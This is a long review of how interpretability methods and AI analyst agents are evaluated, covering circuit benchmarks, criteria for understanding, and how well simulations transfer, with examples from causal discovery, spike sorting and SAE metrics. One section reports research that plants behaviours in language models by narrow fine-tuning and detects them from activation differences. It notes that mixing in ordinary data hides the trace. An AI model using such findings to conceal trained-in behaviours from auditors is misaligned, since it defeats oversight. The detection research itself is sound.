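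GPT-4, the strongest analyst tested, wrote code that passed the test for 33 per cent of the numeric functions and 23 per cent of the string functions. Its verbal descriptions of string functions scored 82 per cent, partly because the matching test forgives small mistakes. Overall, it failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It tended to try common words and miss narrow concepts. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it some example inputs at the start, its score on functions that respond to a concept rose from 56 to 89 per cent. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

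Code with an obvious error can also meet the numeric pass mark. In one of FIND's worked examples, the function stays near 9.7, falls steeply around *x* = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 measured a value of 8.05 at *x* = 5, but its final code places the fall between −6 and 0, so it predicts 0.7 at that point. The code is right almost everywhere else, and its error comes to about 0.04, which is a pass.

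Even a perfect score would not show that an analyst had identified the mechanism. Schwettmann and colleagues replaced some numeric functions with small neural networks trained to approximate them. An analyst who reports a sine wave passes, although the network contains only weighted sums and thresholds.

### What a part does

If intervening on a component changes the output, the component matters. Hu and colleagues argue that the change does not show what the component does, because several accounts of its role may predict it.

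The letter-counting network reports what fraction of the letters so far are x. One analyst thinks a certain component marks which letters are x's, while another thinks the component already holds the final fraction for its own position. They test their claims on the input "x a c x".

| Experiment | Prediction if it marks x's | Prediction if it holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
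| Set the whole component to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Give it, at the second position only, its value from "x x c x" | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 | 1, 1, 1/3, 1/2 |

Ablation supports both accounts, but the swap distinguishes them, because a mark at the second position should affect all later answers and a finished answer should not. Hu and colleagues recommend this approach, in which the researcher states what operation the component performs, then works out where and when an effect should appear and which later quantities should change or stay the same.

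Knowing each component's role may not reveal how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that have to wait before moving. Neural activity in a motor region on both sides of the brain predicts the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could therefore maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. Recordings of normal activity would not have shown this.

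A tester could score this criterion by holding back some interventions, asking the analyst to predict their results, and then carrying them out. Interchange intervention accuracy is a similar measure, but it covers only interventions that swap activations between inputs. Lindsay's highest grade also requires a confirmed experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a related score that needs no answer key, based on whether components with similar descriptions are interchangeable in the network. An analyst who passes a prediction test may still have the wrong explanation if a different explanation makes the same predictions for every intervention tried.

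### A benchmark for explaining components

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues scored explanations of components directly, using InterpBench circuits they had labelled based on the underlying programs. They gave a language model the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. The model had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and identify the task the whole circuit performs.

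The HyVE agent examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to inspect the component's activity, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, the agent tries another, up to three in total. It receives the list of labels only after examining every component, so the list cannot influence its earlier reasoning.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both mark the written answers, and the lower mark counts. A description can get 0, 0.5 or 1. Khan and colleagues checked the marking against human ratings for 17 components and found substantial agreement.

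| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Average mark for descriptions | Tasks identified | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44 per cent. The collection has 43 attention components and 43 labels of the two kinds that suit attention, "aggregator" and "router", so the labels probably divide by type of component. If they do, calling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would score 64 per cent, just below Qwen's result. The descriptions are harder to guess, and even the best models earned little more than half the marks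 for them.

Identifying the task does not require understanding the mechanism either. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, using the same language model for both. Each identified 77 per cent of the tasks, but Claude Code carried out an intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

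The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they failed more often at designing an experiment to settle the question or writing working code. Removing the testing stage lowered Claude's average score for descriptions from 0.58 to 0.51 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45, so much of the score does not depend on testing the proposed roles.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They had used interventions to determine each component's reference role themselves. Claude explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had scored highest for descriptions on the benchmark, explained only one correctly, because it often mistook signals that accompanied the answer for causes of it.

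Published explanations can be wrong, a problem that answer keys taken from programs avoid. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared an agent's explanations with those of human experts on six circuits and found that some disagreements were not clearly the agent's fault. Experts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described this head differently would lose marks, perhaps unfairly.

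### Repairing a fault

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, uses repair to criticise the methods of cell biology. The essay imagines biologists who try to understand a radio by classifying its hundred or so components and removing them one at a time. Their catalogue would help them replace a burnt component, which looks different from a working one, but not repair a radio with several components out of tune, because neither the components' appearance nor their connections would reveal the fault. An engineer could make both repairs, which Lazebnik attributes to circuit diagrams that use standard symbols, give quantities, and make familiar units such as amplifiers easy to recognise.

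A tester could damage copies of a test system and count the faults an analyst repairs. Some faults should be wrong settings, such as altered connection strengths in a network. The tester must also limit how many parts the analyst may change, because replacing the whole system would repair everything. Jonas and Kording damaged the 6502 but did not ask anyone to repair it, and the circuit benchmarks do not include repair.

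People can often repair or modify a system without understanding it well. In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, Kamoun (2017) replies to Lazebnik that biologists can edit genomes much as programmers write new software for a phone, with only a superficial grasp of the hardware. Kamoun also imagines alien scientists who have a complete physical and electronic account of smartphones but cannot explain the QWERTY keyboard, because the explanation lies in the history of typewriters. None of the eight criteria covers such historical questions.

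### Replacing a part

Jonas and Kording suggest that someone understands a brain region if they can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to build a synthetic substitute. Neuroengineers are already trying to build such substitutes for some sensory and memory systems.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried it on language models. For each text, an attention head's weights form a table. Claude Sonnet 4 read summaries of these tables and wrote a Python program for each of 1,664 heads in four models. The programs had to produce the same pattern of weights from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues scored a program's table *Â* against the real table *A* by their overlap:

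Σ min(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ).

In GPT-2, the average overlap was 69 per cent when each head was matched with the best-fitting program from the whole collection. For 96 per cent of heads, that program had been written for a different head.

Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the models, starting with the heads they matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. Results on question-answering tests held up until the programs had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads. But many of these heads may have contributed little. On the same tests, GPT-2 did about as well when the heads were deleted instead of replaced, until roughly half were gone. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement gave similar results for about the first third. Until more heads than that are replaced, success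 with the programs does not show that they preserved anything the tests could detect.

The test could at least detect bad programs. When heads received programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of replacements. But the programs supplied only the attention pattern, while the original model still determined what information each head passed on.

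The true mechanisms of these models are unknown. In a network with a built-in algorithm, a tester could check whether a substitute for one part works and also whether it computes the same variable as the original part. Without the second check, a substitute that works might use an entirely different method.

### Levels and hierarchies

Understanding a system at one of Marr's three levels (purpose, algorithm and implementation) does not settle the other two. A cash register adds, for example, but it might use decimal or binary numbers, and either algorithm could run on mechanical wheels or electronic circuits. He et al., who give this example, report that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation, have begun to study algorithms, and have given relatively little attention to purpose.

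Scoring this criterion requires an answer key for each level. Khan and colleagues' benchmark partly meets this need by providing the components' locations and scoring descriptions of their roles and of the overall task. An analyst might still answer correctly at every level without understanding how the levels fit together, for instance by identifying a circuit's task from the examples and guessing a component's role from its type.

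An engineer's hierarchical account supplies those connections. Jonas and Kording wanted such an account of the 6502, covering its modules, their inputs and outputs, and the smaller parts inside them, but did not score it. A tester could compare the analyst's grouping of the transistors with the designers' grouping at every level, then use new inputs to test the function the analyst assigned to each group.

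Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, describes an apparently simpler standard, under which an engineer who has drawn a radio's circuit diagram understands how it works and has enough information to reproduce its function. Understanding and reproduction may go together for a radio with a hundred parts, but the 6502's wiring diagram was enough to run the games without explaining how the chip computes. A hierarchical account describes the same connections in groups that a person can follow. Even a correct account of this kind would not explain the particular program the chip was running, and a brain or trained network might not divide into such clear groups.

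### Compressing the system

Several authors connect understanding with compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's version, in which a person who understands a subject better can produce more information about it from less memorised material.

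One way to score this is to add the length of a description to the length of the corrections it needs:

total length = *L*(description) + *L*(corrections).

The network that reports fractions of x's would do well on this score. With an alphabet of three letters, a table of its answers for every ten-letter input has 59,049 rows, but a three-line program replaces the table and needs no corrections. Huang and colleagues used a similar trade-off between length and accuracy to search for short programs that match trained transformers, but they had no known algorithm to check the programs against. A short program may also describe the network's behaviour without describing its mechanism, since different algorithms can produce the same table.

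Lillicrap and Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, would call an understanding meaningful only if it is compact, and they doubt that networks trained on complicated tasks can be understood this way. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similar set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think Go has so many useful rules that any short list would leave out much that matters, and that a network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity. Recognising everyday objects is similar, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

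According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers using computers to compress networks for a standard image-recognition task could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people still could not understand the compressed networks. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks and brains learn, since a few pages of code can specify an artificial network's architecture and learning rule.

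Their argument is strongest against the possibility of a short description of an entire network. It does not rule out short descriptions of particular behaviours, and they accept that some domains are simple, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. They also concede that people may eventually understand a network trained to recognise images, and that strong modularity or other properties might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

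Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), replies that what scientists find intelligible depends on their skills and tools. Thompson draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that standards of intelligibility change over time. A theory that baffles researchers today may therefore be usable later. Thompson also warns that a preference for simple theories may mislead scientists if the true explanation is complex. On this view, compactness makes an explanation more useful to people but is not evidence that it is correct.

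Existing test systems cannot settle this disagreement, because their designers usually start with a short program. A fairer test would include networks with no short description, such as one trained to memorise 1,000 random yes-or-no answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so the chance that a random list has such a description is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If a method offered a short rule to explain all the answers, the rule would almost certainly be wrong.

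### The criteria compared

| Criterion | Who proposed or uses it | Possible score | Has anyone scored it? | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating parts | Common practice in both fields | Precision and recall | Yes, in most benchmarks | What the parts do |
| Predicting behaviour | He and colleagues | Accuracy on new inputs | Yes, in FIND | Which mechanism produces the behaviour |
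| Predicting interventions | Hu and colleagues | Accuracy on interventions held back by the tester | Partly, with swaps | Rival explanations with the same predictions |
| Repair | Lazebnik | Share of new faults repaired | Not in the circuit benchmarks | How the working system computes |
| Synthetic replacement | Jonas and Kording | Performance compared with deleting the part | By Hayes and colleagues, without an answer key | Whether the original works the same way |
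| Marr's three levels | Marr and Poggio | One answer key per level | Partly, by Khan and colleagues | How the levels connect |
| Hierarchical account | Jonas and Kording | Agreement on groups and their functions | By expert opinion only | What program the system is running |
| Compression | Wilkenfeld; Lillicrap and Kording | Length of description plus corrections | Partly, without an answer key | Whether the short description matches the mechanism |

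### The feeling of understanding

An analyst's feeling of having understood does not belong in the table. The philosopher Carl Craver, whom Thompson quotes, warns that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". The feeling also varies in strength between people, so analysts' reports of satisfaction might reflect differences between the analysts more than the quality of the method.

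De Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from the ability to use a theory, and both from understanding the phenomenon itself. His work suggests testing the ability to use a theory, which a tester can do by giving an analyst's written explanation to someone else and asking them to predict the results of new experiments from it. But as Thompson points out, a person can fully understand and use a theory that is wrong, so the tester still needs to compare the predictions with the test system.

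A test system can also show how misleading the feeling of understanding is. Analysts could state how confident they are in each explanation before the tester marks it right or wrong. If they felt certain about 100 explanations and only 60 were right, researchers would know how far to discount similar confidence on that kind of system.

### An analyst with a lookup table

Suppose an analyst can repair every fault in a 6502 processor by measuring its voltages and looking up the pattern in a huge table that lists which transistors to replace. The analyst has no idea what a register is or how the chip adds two numbers.

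This analyst fully meets the repair criterion and does fairly well on two others. The table gives the location of every fault and, read in reverse, shows which voltages will change if a given transistor fails. But it contains nothing about a healthy chip running a new program, so the analyst cannot predict the chip's behaviour. The analyst also cannot design a substitute for the adder, explain the chip's algorithm or group its transistors into modules. The table is not a compressed description of the chip either, since it is far longer than the wiring diagram.

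A tester could make such a table impractical by combining faults. If each transistor can fail in only one way, the chip has 3,510 possible single faults, about 6.2 million pairs and about 7.2 billion combinations of three. Somebody who had studied only single faults but could repair random combinations would probably have learned something general about the chip. But they might only have learned how faults combine, so the tester should also ask for predictions about new programs.

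Conversely, an engineer may be able to explain every module but lack the information to find a particular fault. Lazebnik writes that the radio that inspired his essay was still broken partly because he had lost its diagram. Someone who only needs working chips would still prefer the analyst with the table.

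## Whether success on a simulation carries over to the real system

Suppose a method for finding connections between neurons has a false positive rate of 5 per cent on simulated recordings. A researcher who expects the same rate on recordings from a mouse is assuming that the simulation and the mouse don't differ in any way that affects it. If that assumption is wrong, the method's findings can be much less reliable than expected. In the earlier example with 100 candidate mechanisms, a rise in the false positive rate from 5 to 15 per cent cut the chance that a reported mechanism was real from 82 to 60 per cent.

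### What has to be similar

A method's error rate on a simulation carries over to the real system if the two systems match in the properties that affect that rate. A simulation can therefore be a good test even if it differs from the real system in most other respects.

A spike-sorting program receives only voltages from electrodes. If the simulated voltages have realistic noise, spike shapes and spike times, it doesn't matter whether they come from detailed model neurons or a simple formula, or whether the simulated tissue computes anything. But in a real experiment, electrodes can shift slowly relative to the cells, which changes the spike shapes during the recording. Researchers call this shift drift. A simulation without drift may badly underestimate the program's errors, however detailed its neurons are.

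A simulation needs to resemble the real system less closely to show which of two methods is better than to predict their error rates. Two programs could both make twice as many errors on real recordings as on simulated ones and still rank in the same order. The order changes only if the difference between the systems hurts one program much more than the other. Drift in the real recordings could do this if only one program corrected for it.

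Nobody has a complete list of the properties that matter for a given method. Researchers have often discovered one only after a method passed its tests and then failed on more realistic data.

### Testing a method on its own assumptions

Developers often simulate data from the same distributions and processes that their method assumes. Lotterhos, Moore and Stapleton (2018) say in *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility* that this generally favours the method. For example, non-negative matrix factorisation would have this advantage if it were tested only on data made by multiplying two non-negative tables.

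Their main example is a test for genes under natural selection. A statistic called *F*ST measures how much the frequency of a genetic variant differs between populations. Frequencies drift apart by chance across the genome, so geneticists look for places where *F*ST is unusually high. Lewontin and Krakauer proposed this in 1973, and critics quickly pointed out that the spread of *F*ST also depends on sample sizes and the populations' shared history. A 1996 version corrected for sample size but still ignored shared history. It was cited more than 1,500 times, although its developers had tested it only on fairly simple simulations. When Lotterhos and Whitlock simulated populations with shared ancestry in 2014, the 1996 version produced many false positives. Newer versions that account for relatedness have much lower false positive rates.

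Suppose a researcher samples ten populations. If their histories are independent, *F*ST at places in the genome without selection roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and 5 per cent of those places exceed 1.88 times the average. But if the ten populations come from two old ones that each recently split into five, each place has only two independent allele frequencies. The distribution then has one degree of freedom, and 17 per cent of places without selection exceed the same threshold. A simulation of ten independent populations would still give 5 per cent, so it would not reveal the error.

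Similar mistakes can affect conclusions about people. Two studies in 2005 reported signs of continuing selection on genes that affect brain size. Models of human history that include population growth and geographic structure can produce the same patterns without selection.

### A clue that real data lack

A simulation can also contain an unintended pattern that reveals the answer. The best-documented case is in causal discovery, the attempt to infer from measurements alone which variables influence which. Developers usually test causal discovery methods on random networks in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that variance tends to increase from cause to effect in such networks, because a variable takes on variation from its causes and adds noise of its own.

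Take a chain of three variables, in which *A* influences *B* and *B* influences *C*:

*A* = *N*₁, *B* = *A* + *N*₂, *C* = *B* + *N*₃,

where the three noise terms are independent and have a variance of 1. The variances of *A*, *B* and *C* are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance puts them in causal order. Reisach and colleagues call the strength of this clue varsortability. It is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, and ties count as half. The chain has three paths (*A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *A* to *C* through *B*).

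| Version of the data | Variances of *A*, *B*, *C* | Order by variance | Varsortability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1, 2, 3 | *A*, *B*, *C* | 1 |
| *A* in units one tenth the size | 100, 2, 3 | *B*, *C*, *A* | 1/3 |
| Every variable rescaled to variance 1 | 1, 1, 1 | None | 1/2 |

Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple program, sortnregress, to test how well a method could do using this clue alone. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops any predictors that don't help. In the example, *A* adds nothing to the prediction of *C* once *B* is included, so the program keeps only the arrows from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*. That is the correct network, but the program would get it wrong if *A* were recorded in smaller units.

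With commonly used simulation settings, varsortability averaged above 0.94. Two prominent methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM, did very well on these data, and sortnregress did about as well. After Reisach and colleagues rescaled the variables, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse. Another version of GOLEM improved but still didn't recover the true networks. On a real protein-signalling data set, varsortability was only 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and the results didn't follow the pattern seen in the simulations.

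Choosing sensible units doesn't guarantee that effects will vary more than their causes, so variance may still be a poor clue to which is which. A dart player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the player's distance may well vary more than the dart's, even with both in centimetres.

Rescaling removes the differences in variance but leaves another clue to the causal order. In the three-variable chain, the correlation between *A* and *B* is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the correlation between *B* and *C* is 2/√6, or 0.82. A program could guess that the chain starts at the end with the weaker correlation. Reisach and colleagues found that this rule beats chance on simulated chains, which it does because of how designers usually draw the weights and the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, a chain running from *C* to *A* can produce exactly the same rescaled data,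 so the direction can't be inferred from the data alone.

Variance is also a clue to the causal order in many nonlinear simulations. For one type of network, Reisach and colleagues sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance. The resulting network wrongly predicted the effect of an intervention for about 8 pairs of variables on average, compared with about 60 for a random order. A developer who compared a new method only with random networks might mistake a result like this for real progress.

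### Planted behaviours that are too easy to find

Interpretability researchers often plant a behaviour in a language model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a narrow set of texts, then check whether their tools can find the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that this training leaves a trace that is visible even when the model reads unrelated text.

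They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens they calculated the average difference in the activations of a middle layer,

δ = mean(*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)),

and used a standard tool to translate δ into words. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the translated words included "Culinary". When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began a cake recipe.

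Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. They gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

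They propose overfitting as the explanation. All the training texts share a subject, so a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they reset the activations along δ to their original values. Three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected from overfitting. The third had changed so much in training that resetting almost any direction disrupted it.

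The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A tool that passes a test on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore have detected only the trace, and it could miss a similar behaviour learned from varied training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training text with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming only the general subject. In one small Llama model, the trace disappeared when they added a tenth as much ordinary text as training text, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

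### How natural are Tracr and InterpBench networks?

The circuit benchmarks plant entire algorithms, so the same worry applies to them. Tracr's compiled networks are the least natural, because each variable has its own place in the residual stream. A method that examines one dimension at a time could work perfectly on these networks and fail on a trained network whose features overlap. Lindner and colleagues' compression experiment supports this concern, because even a little training led the sorting model to represent positions differently from the way the compiler does.

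InterpBench describes its networks, which have trained weights, as more realistic than compiled ones. Geng and colleagues' results give this some support, since the built-in circuits matched the full models' answers about as often as the hand-found circuit for indirect objects did. But a network can pass this comparison and still be unusual inside. Ordinary training, unlike InterpBench's, does not penalise components outside a chosen circuit for affecting the answer, so language models often have backup components that partly compensate for an ablation. If InterpBench's networks lack these backups, testing a method on them won't show whether backups would confuse it. InterpBench's circuits are also much smaller than the hand-found one.

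Khan and colleagues' agents provide a small direct test of transfer, based on only one circuit in Llama-3-8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro described InterpBench components slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did far worse on the Llama circuit. A researcher who had picked the agent that described the benchmark components best would have done badly on that circuit.

### Spike sorting on simulated and real recordings

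Spike sorting offers much better evidence, because researchers know the correct answer for some real recordings as well as for simulated ones. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* ran ten programs on 650 recordings with about 35,000 known neurons. Some were paired recordings, in which a second probe gives one neuron's true spike times. One set had been sorted by hand. The rest were simulations, which supplied nearly all the neurons. One group of simulations placed real spike shapes in artificial noise, but there was no group of hybrid recordings, which are real recordings with artificial spikes added.

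For each known neuron, the accuracy is

matched spikes / (matched + missed + false spikes).

If a neuron fires 100 times and a program finds 80 of those spikes plus 20 false ones, the accuracy is 80/120, or 0.67.

The rankings agreed only in part. Four programs (IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS) were each among the most accurate on at least six of the 13 groups of recordings, and had the highest precision on paired recordings. Choosing any of these four would have worked reasonably well on either kind of data. Other results depended more on the data. Tridesclous, for example, was among the best programs on both groups of recordings from one simulator and on paired recordings from the retina, but much less accurate on most of the rest.

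KiloSort2 had a higher average accuracy than its predecessor, KiloSort, especially on paired recordings. But in the simulations, KiloSort found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8. The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because the average covered only neurons with strong signals, while the count covered all neurons. SpyKING CIRCUS also ranked much lower by this count than by average accuracy.

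The programs also made different kinds of mistakes on simulated and paired recordings. On paired recordings, precision was generally much lower than recall, so false spikes were a bigger problem than missed ones. In the simulations it was often the other way round, so a neuroscientist who relied on them would probably worry about the wrong kind of error. *SpikeForest* cites this difference as a sign that even sophisticated simulations may not reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real tissue.

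The real recordings are an imperfect standard too. One paired group contains 15 neurons, only 11 of which had signals strong enough for any program to sort. Wrongly splitting or merging a single neuron can shift a program's average by 0.05, which is enough to change which program ranks first. Paired recordings also can't show how many false neurons a program reports, because the true spike times of the other cells are unknown. In the simulations, where false neurons can be counted, KiloSort2 reported the most.

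### Later comparisons

*Spike sorting with Kilosort4* compared several programs on simulated recordings and found that many did equally well on strong signals when there was no drift. This agrees with the SpikeForest results on paired recordings, where IronClust, KiloSort2 and SpyKING CIRCUS performed similarly. The Kilosort4 paper describes the available paired recordings as very short and taken from anaesthetised animals, and therefore easier to sort than long recordings from awake ones, although SpikeForest did include 29 recordings from awake mice. Most recordings from awake animals have drift, so the agreement may not extend to them. *RT-Sort* adds that neurons with known spike times tend to have larger spikes and fire more often, which also makes them easier to sort.

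In *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth* (November 2026), Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues report new paired recordings from awake mice and conclude that conventional benchmarks probably overestimate how well spike-sorting programs work in an awake brain. Missed spikes were concentrated in rapid bursts that overlapped with other cells' spikes. The programs seem to have detected most of these spikes but assigned them to the wrong neuron. About half of the false spikes probably came from overlapping spikes that the programs separated incorrectly.

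Spike-sorting errors that depend on neural activity are worse than the same number of random ones. If a program tends to swap spikes between two neurons whenever both are active, an analysis of their timing may find a relationship that doesn't exist. A researcher who tested a connectivity method on simulated spikes with random errors would not see this problem.

When the true spike times are unknown, researchers sometimes use automatic quality checks instead. *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* applied such checks to the output of four programs on three real recordings. Its new program, Lupin, found about as many good neurons as Kilosort4 and fewer noisy ones. The similarity to Lupin's results on synthetic data is encouraging, but the quality checks are imperfect. In one group of SpikeForest simulations, a neuron's firing rate predicted accuracy well for KiloSort2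 but much less well for IronClust, for which signal strength was a better predictor.

Together, the spike-sorting studies suggest that simulations can help researchers choose which programs to try, but simulations are a poor basis for estimating how many errors a program will make in an awake animal.

### Reproducing known failures

Nobody has a second, independent way to measure the features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue indirectly that SynthSAEBench, their simulation with planted features, resembles a language model. Many of their results match what researchers had already seen in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs learned better features than Matching Pursuit SAEs but reconstructed their inputs less accurately, and classifiers trained with the correct answers outperformed all the SAEs. Allowing more features to be active at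 once raised recall and lowered precision, and two popular types of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed about equally well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average size of the simulated activations to the average in a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They estimate that the planted features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

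Reproducing known failures is better evidence than a general impression of realism, since an unrealistic simulation could easily have lacked them. But it provides little evidence about whether the particular settings are right. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how strongly the features were correlated, how often they were active or how deep the hierarchy was, the contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs remained. The contrast therefore can't show that the original settings match a language model, but it is more likely to carry over to one because it doesn't depend on getting those settings right.

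The paper acknowledges that the number of features in a language model and the strength of their correlations are unknown. The simulation also assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts. The paper therefore describes the simulation as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reason to take failures in the simulation seriously, but it gives less reason to trust a success.

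### Checking proxy metrics before using them

Researchers compare SAEs for language models using proxy metrics, many of them collected in the SAEBench suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested three of these metrics using SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the simulation and checked whether the metrics ranked them in the same order as the ground truth.

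Sparse probing picks a few of the SAE's features and measures how well they alone can detect a property of the text, such as whether it is in French. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that this impairs recognition of that category more than recognition of related ones. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that conflates two properties, such as profession and gender, then deletes the features most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much the conflation decreases. The synthetic versions use planted features instead of professions and languages.

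The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC, the average similarity between matched learned and true directions. The correlation is 1 if the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as the MCC and −1 if it reverses that order. These results are for planted features common enough for the SAEs to have the capacity to represent them.

| Metric and number of SAE features used | Lowest number | Middle number | Highest number |
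|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The standard setting for TPP and SCR is 10 features. At that setting, TPP showed no relation to the ground truth. SCR looks acceptable there, but it gave an artificial SAE with perfect features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, SCR tended to give higher scores to worse SAEs.

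Chanin also tracked four SAEs during training on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. With 500 features, TPP and SCR scores fell during training, as if training made an SAE worse. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting. A version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five was the most reliable metric overall. Its scores varied by about 0.2 per cent when Chanin repeated the evaluation with different random seeds, whereas some TPP scores varied by 39 per cent.

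Sparse probing also has weaknesses. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single planted features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't take the learned directions into account. When Chanin shuffled the directions in an SAE for Gemma, giving each feature another feature's direction, the sparse-probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the score for automatic descriptions didn't change. TPP and SCR dropped to about zero, so the two metrics that failed the audit can detect a serious fault that sparse probing, the best metric, misses. One part of RAVEL, a metric that tests whether features can be used to edit one fact without disturbing others, also fell, from 0.697 to 0.290. That score had little random variation, but Chanin could not test it on the simulation because it requires a real language model.

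### How far the audit depends on its simulation

Chanin repeated the synthetic test on three altered versions of the simulation. At the standard setting, the correlation between SCR and the MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often, so a researcher who had used only the first of these versions would have approved SCR.

TPP did much better on all three altered versions of the simulation, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77, compared with 0.18 on the original. (These figures include some deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one.) On one version, sparse probing had a correlation of zero among the trained SAEs, which Chanin attributes to an unusual relation between the MCC and the number of active features. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so all these correlations are rough. The case against TPP therefore rests more on its decline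 during training on Gemma than on the synthetic test.

This reasoning is also somewhat circular. Part of the evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic is that it agrees with SAEBench about Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, and Chanin then uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench's metrics. The measurements on Gemma are valuable because they don't rely on the simulation.

### Designing a test that can carry over

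The SCR results are a good reason to vary a simulation's settings before using it to judge a method. Researchers don't need to know which setting is correct if the result holds across a wide range of them, and if the result changes, they know which property to measure in the real system. Versteeg and colleagues make a similar point about neural dynamics, where choices about inputs, feedback or the number of latent variables can greatly affect which model best captures the true system.

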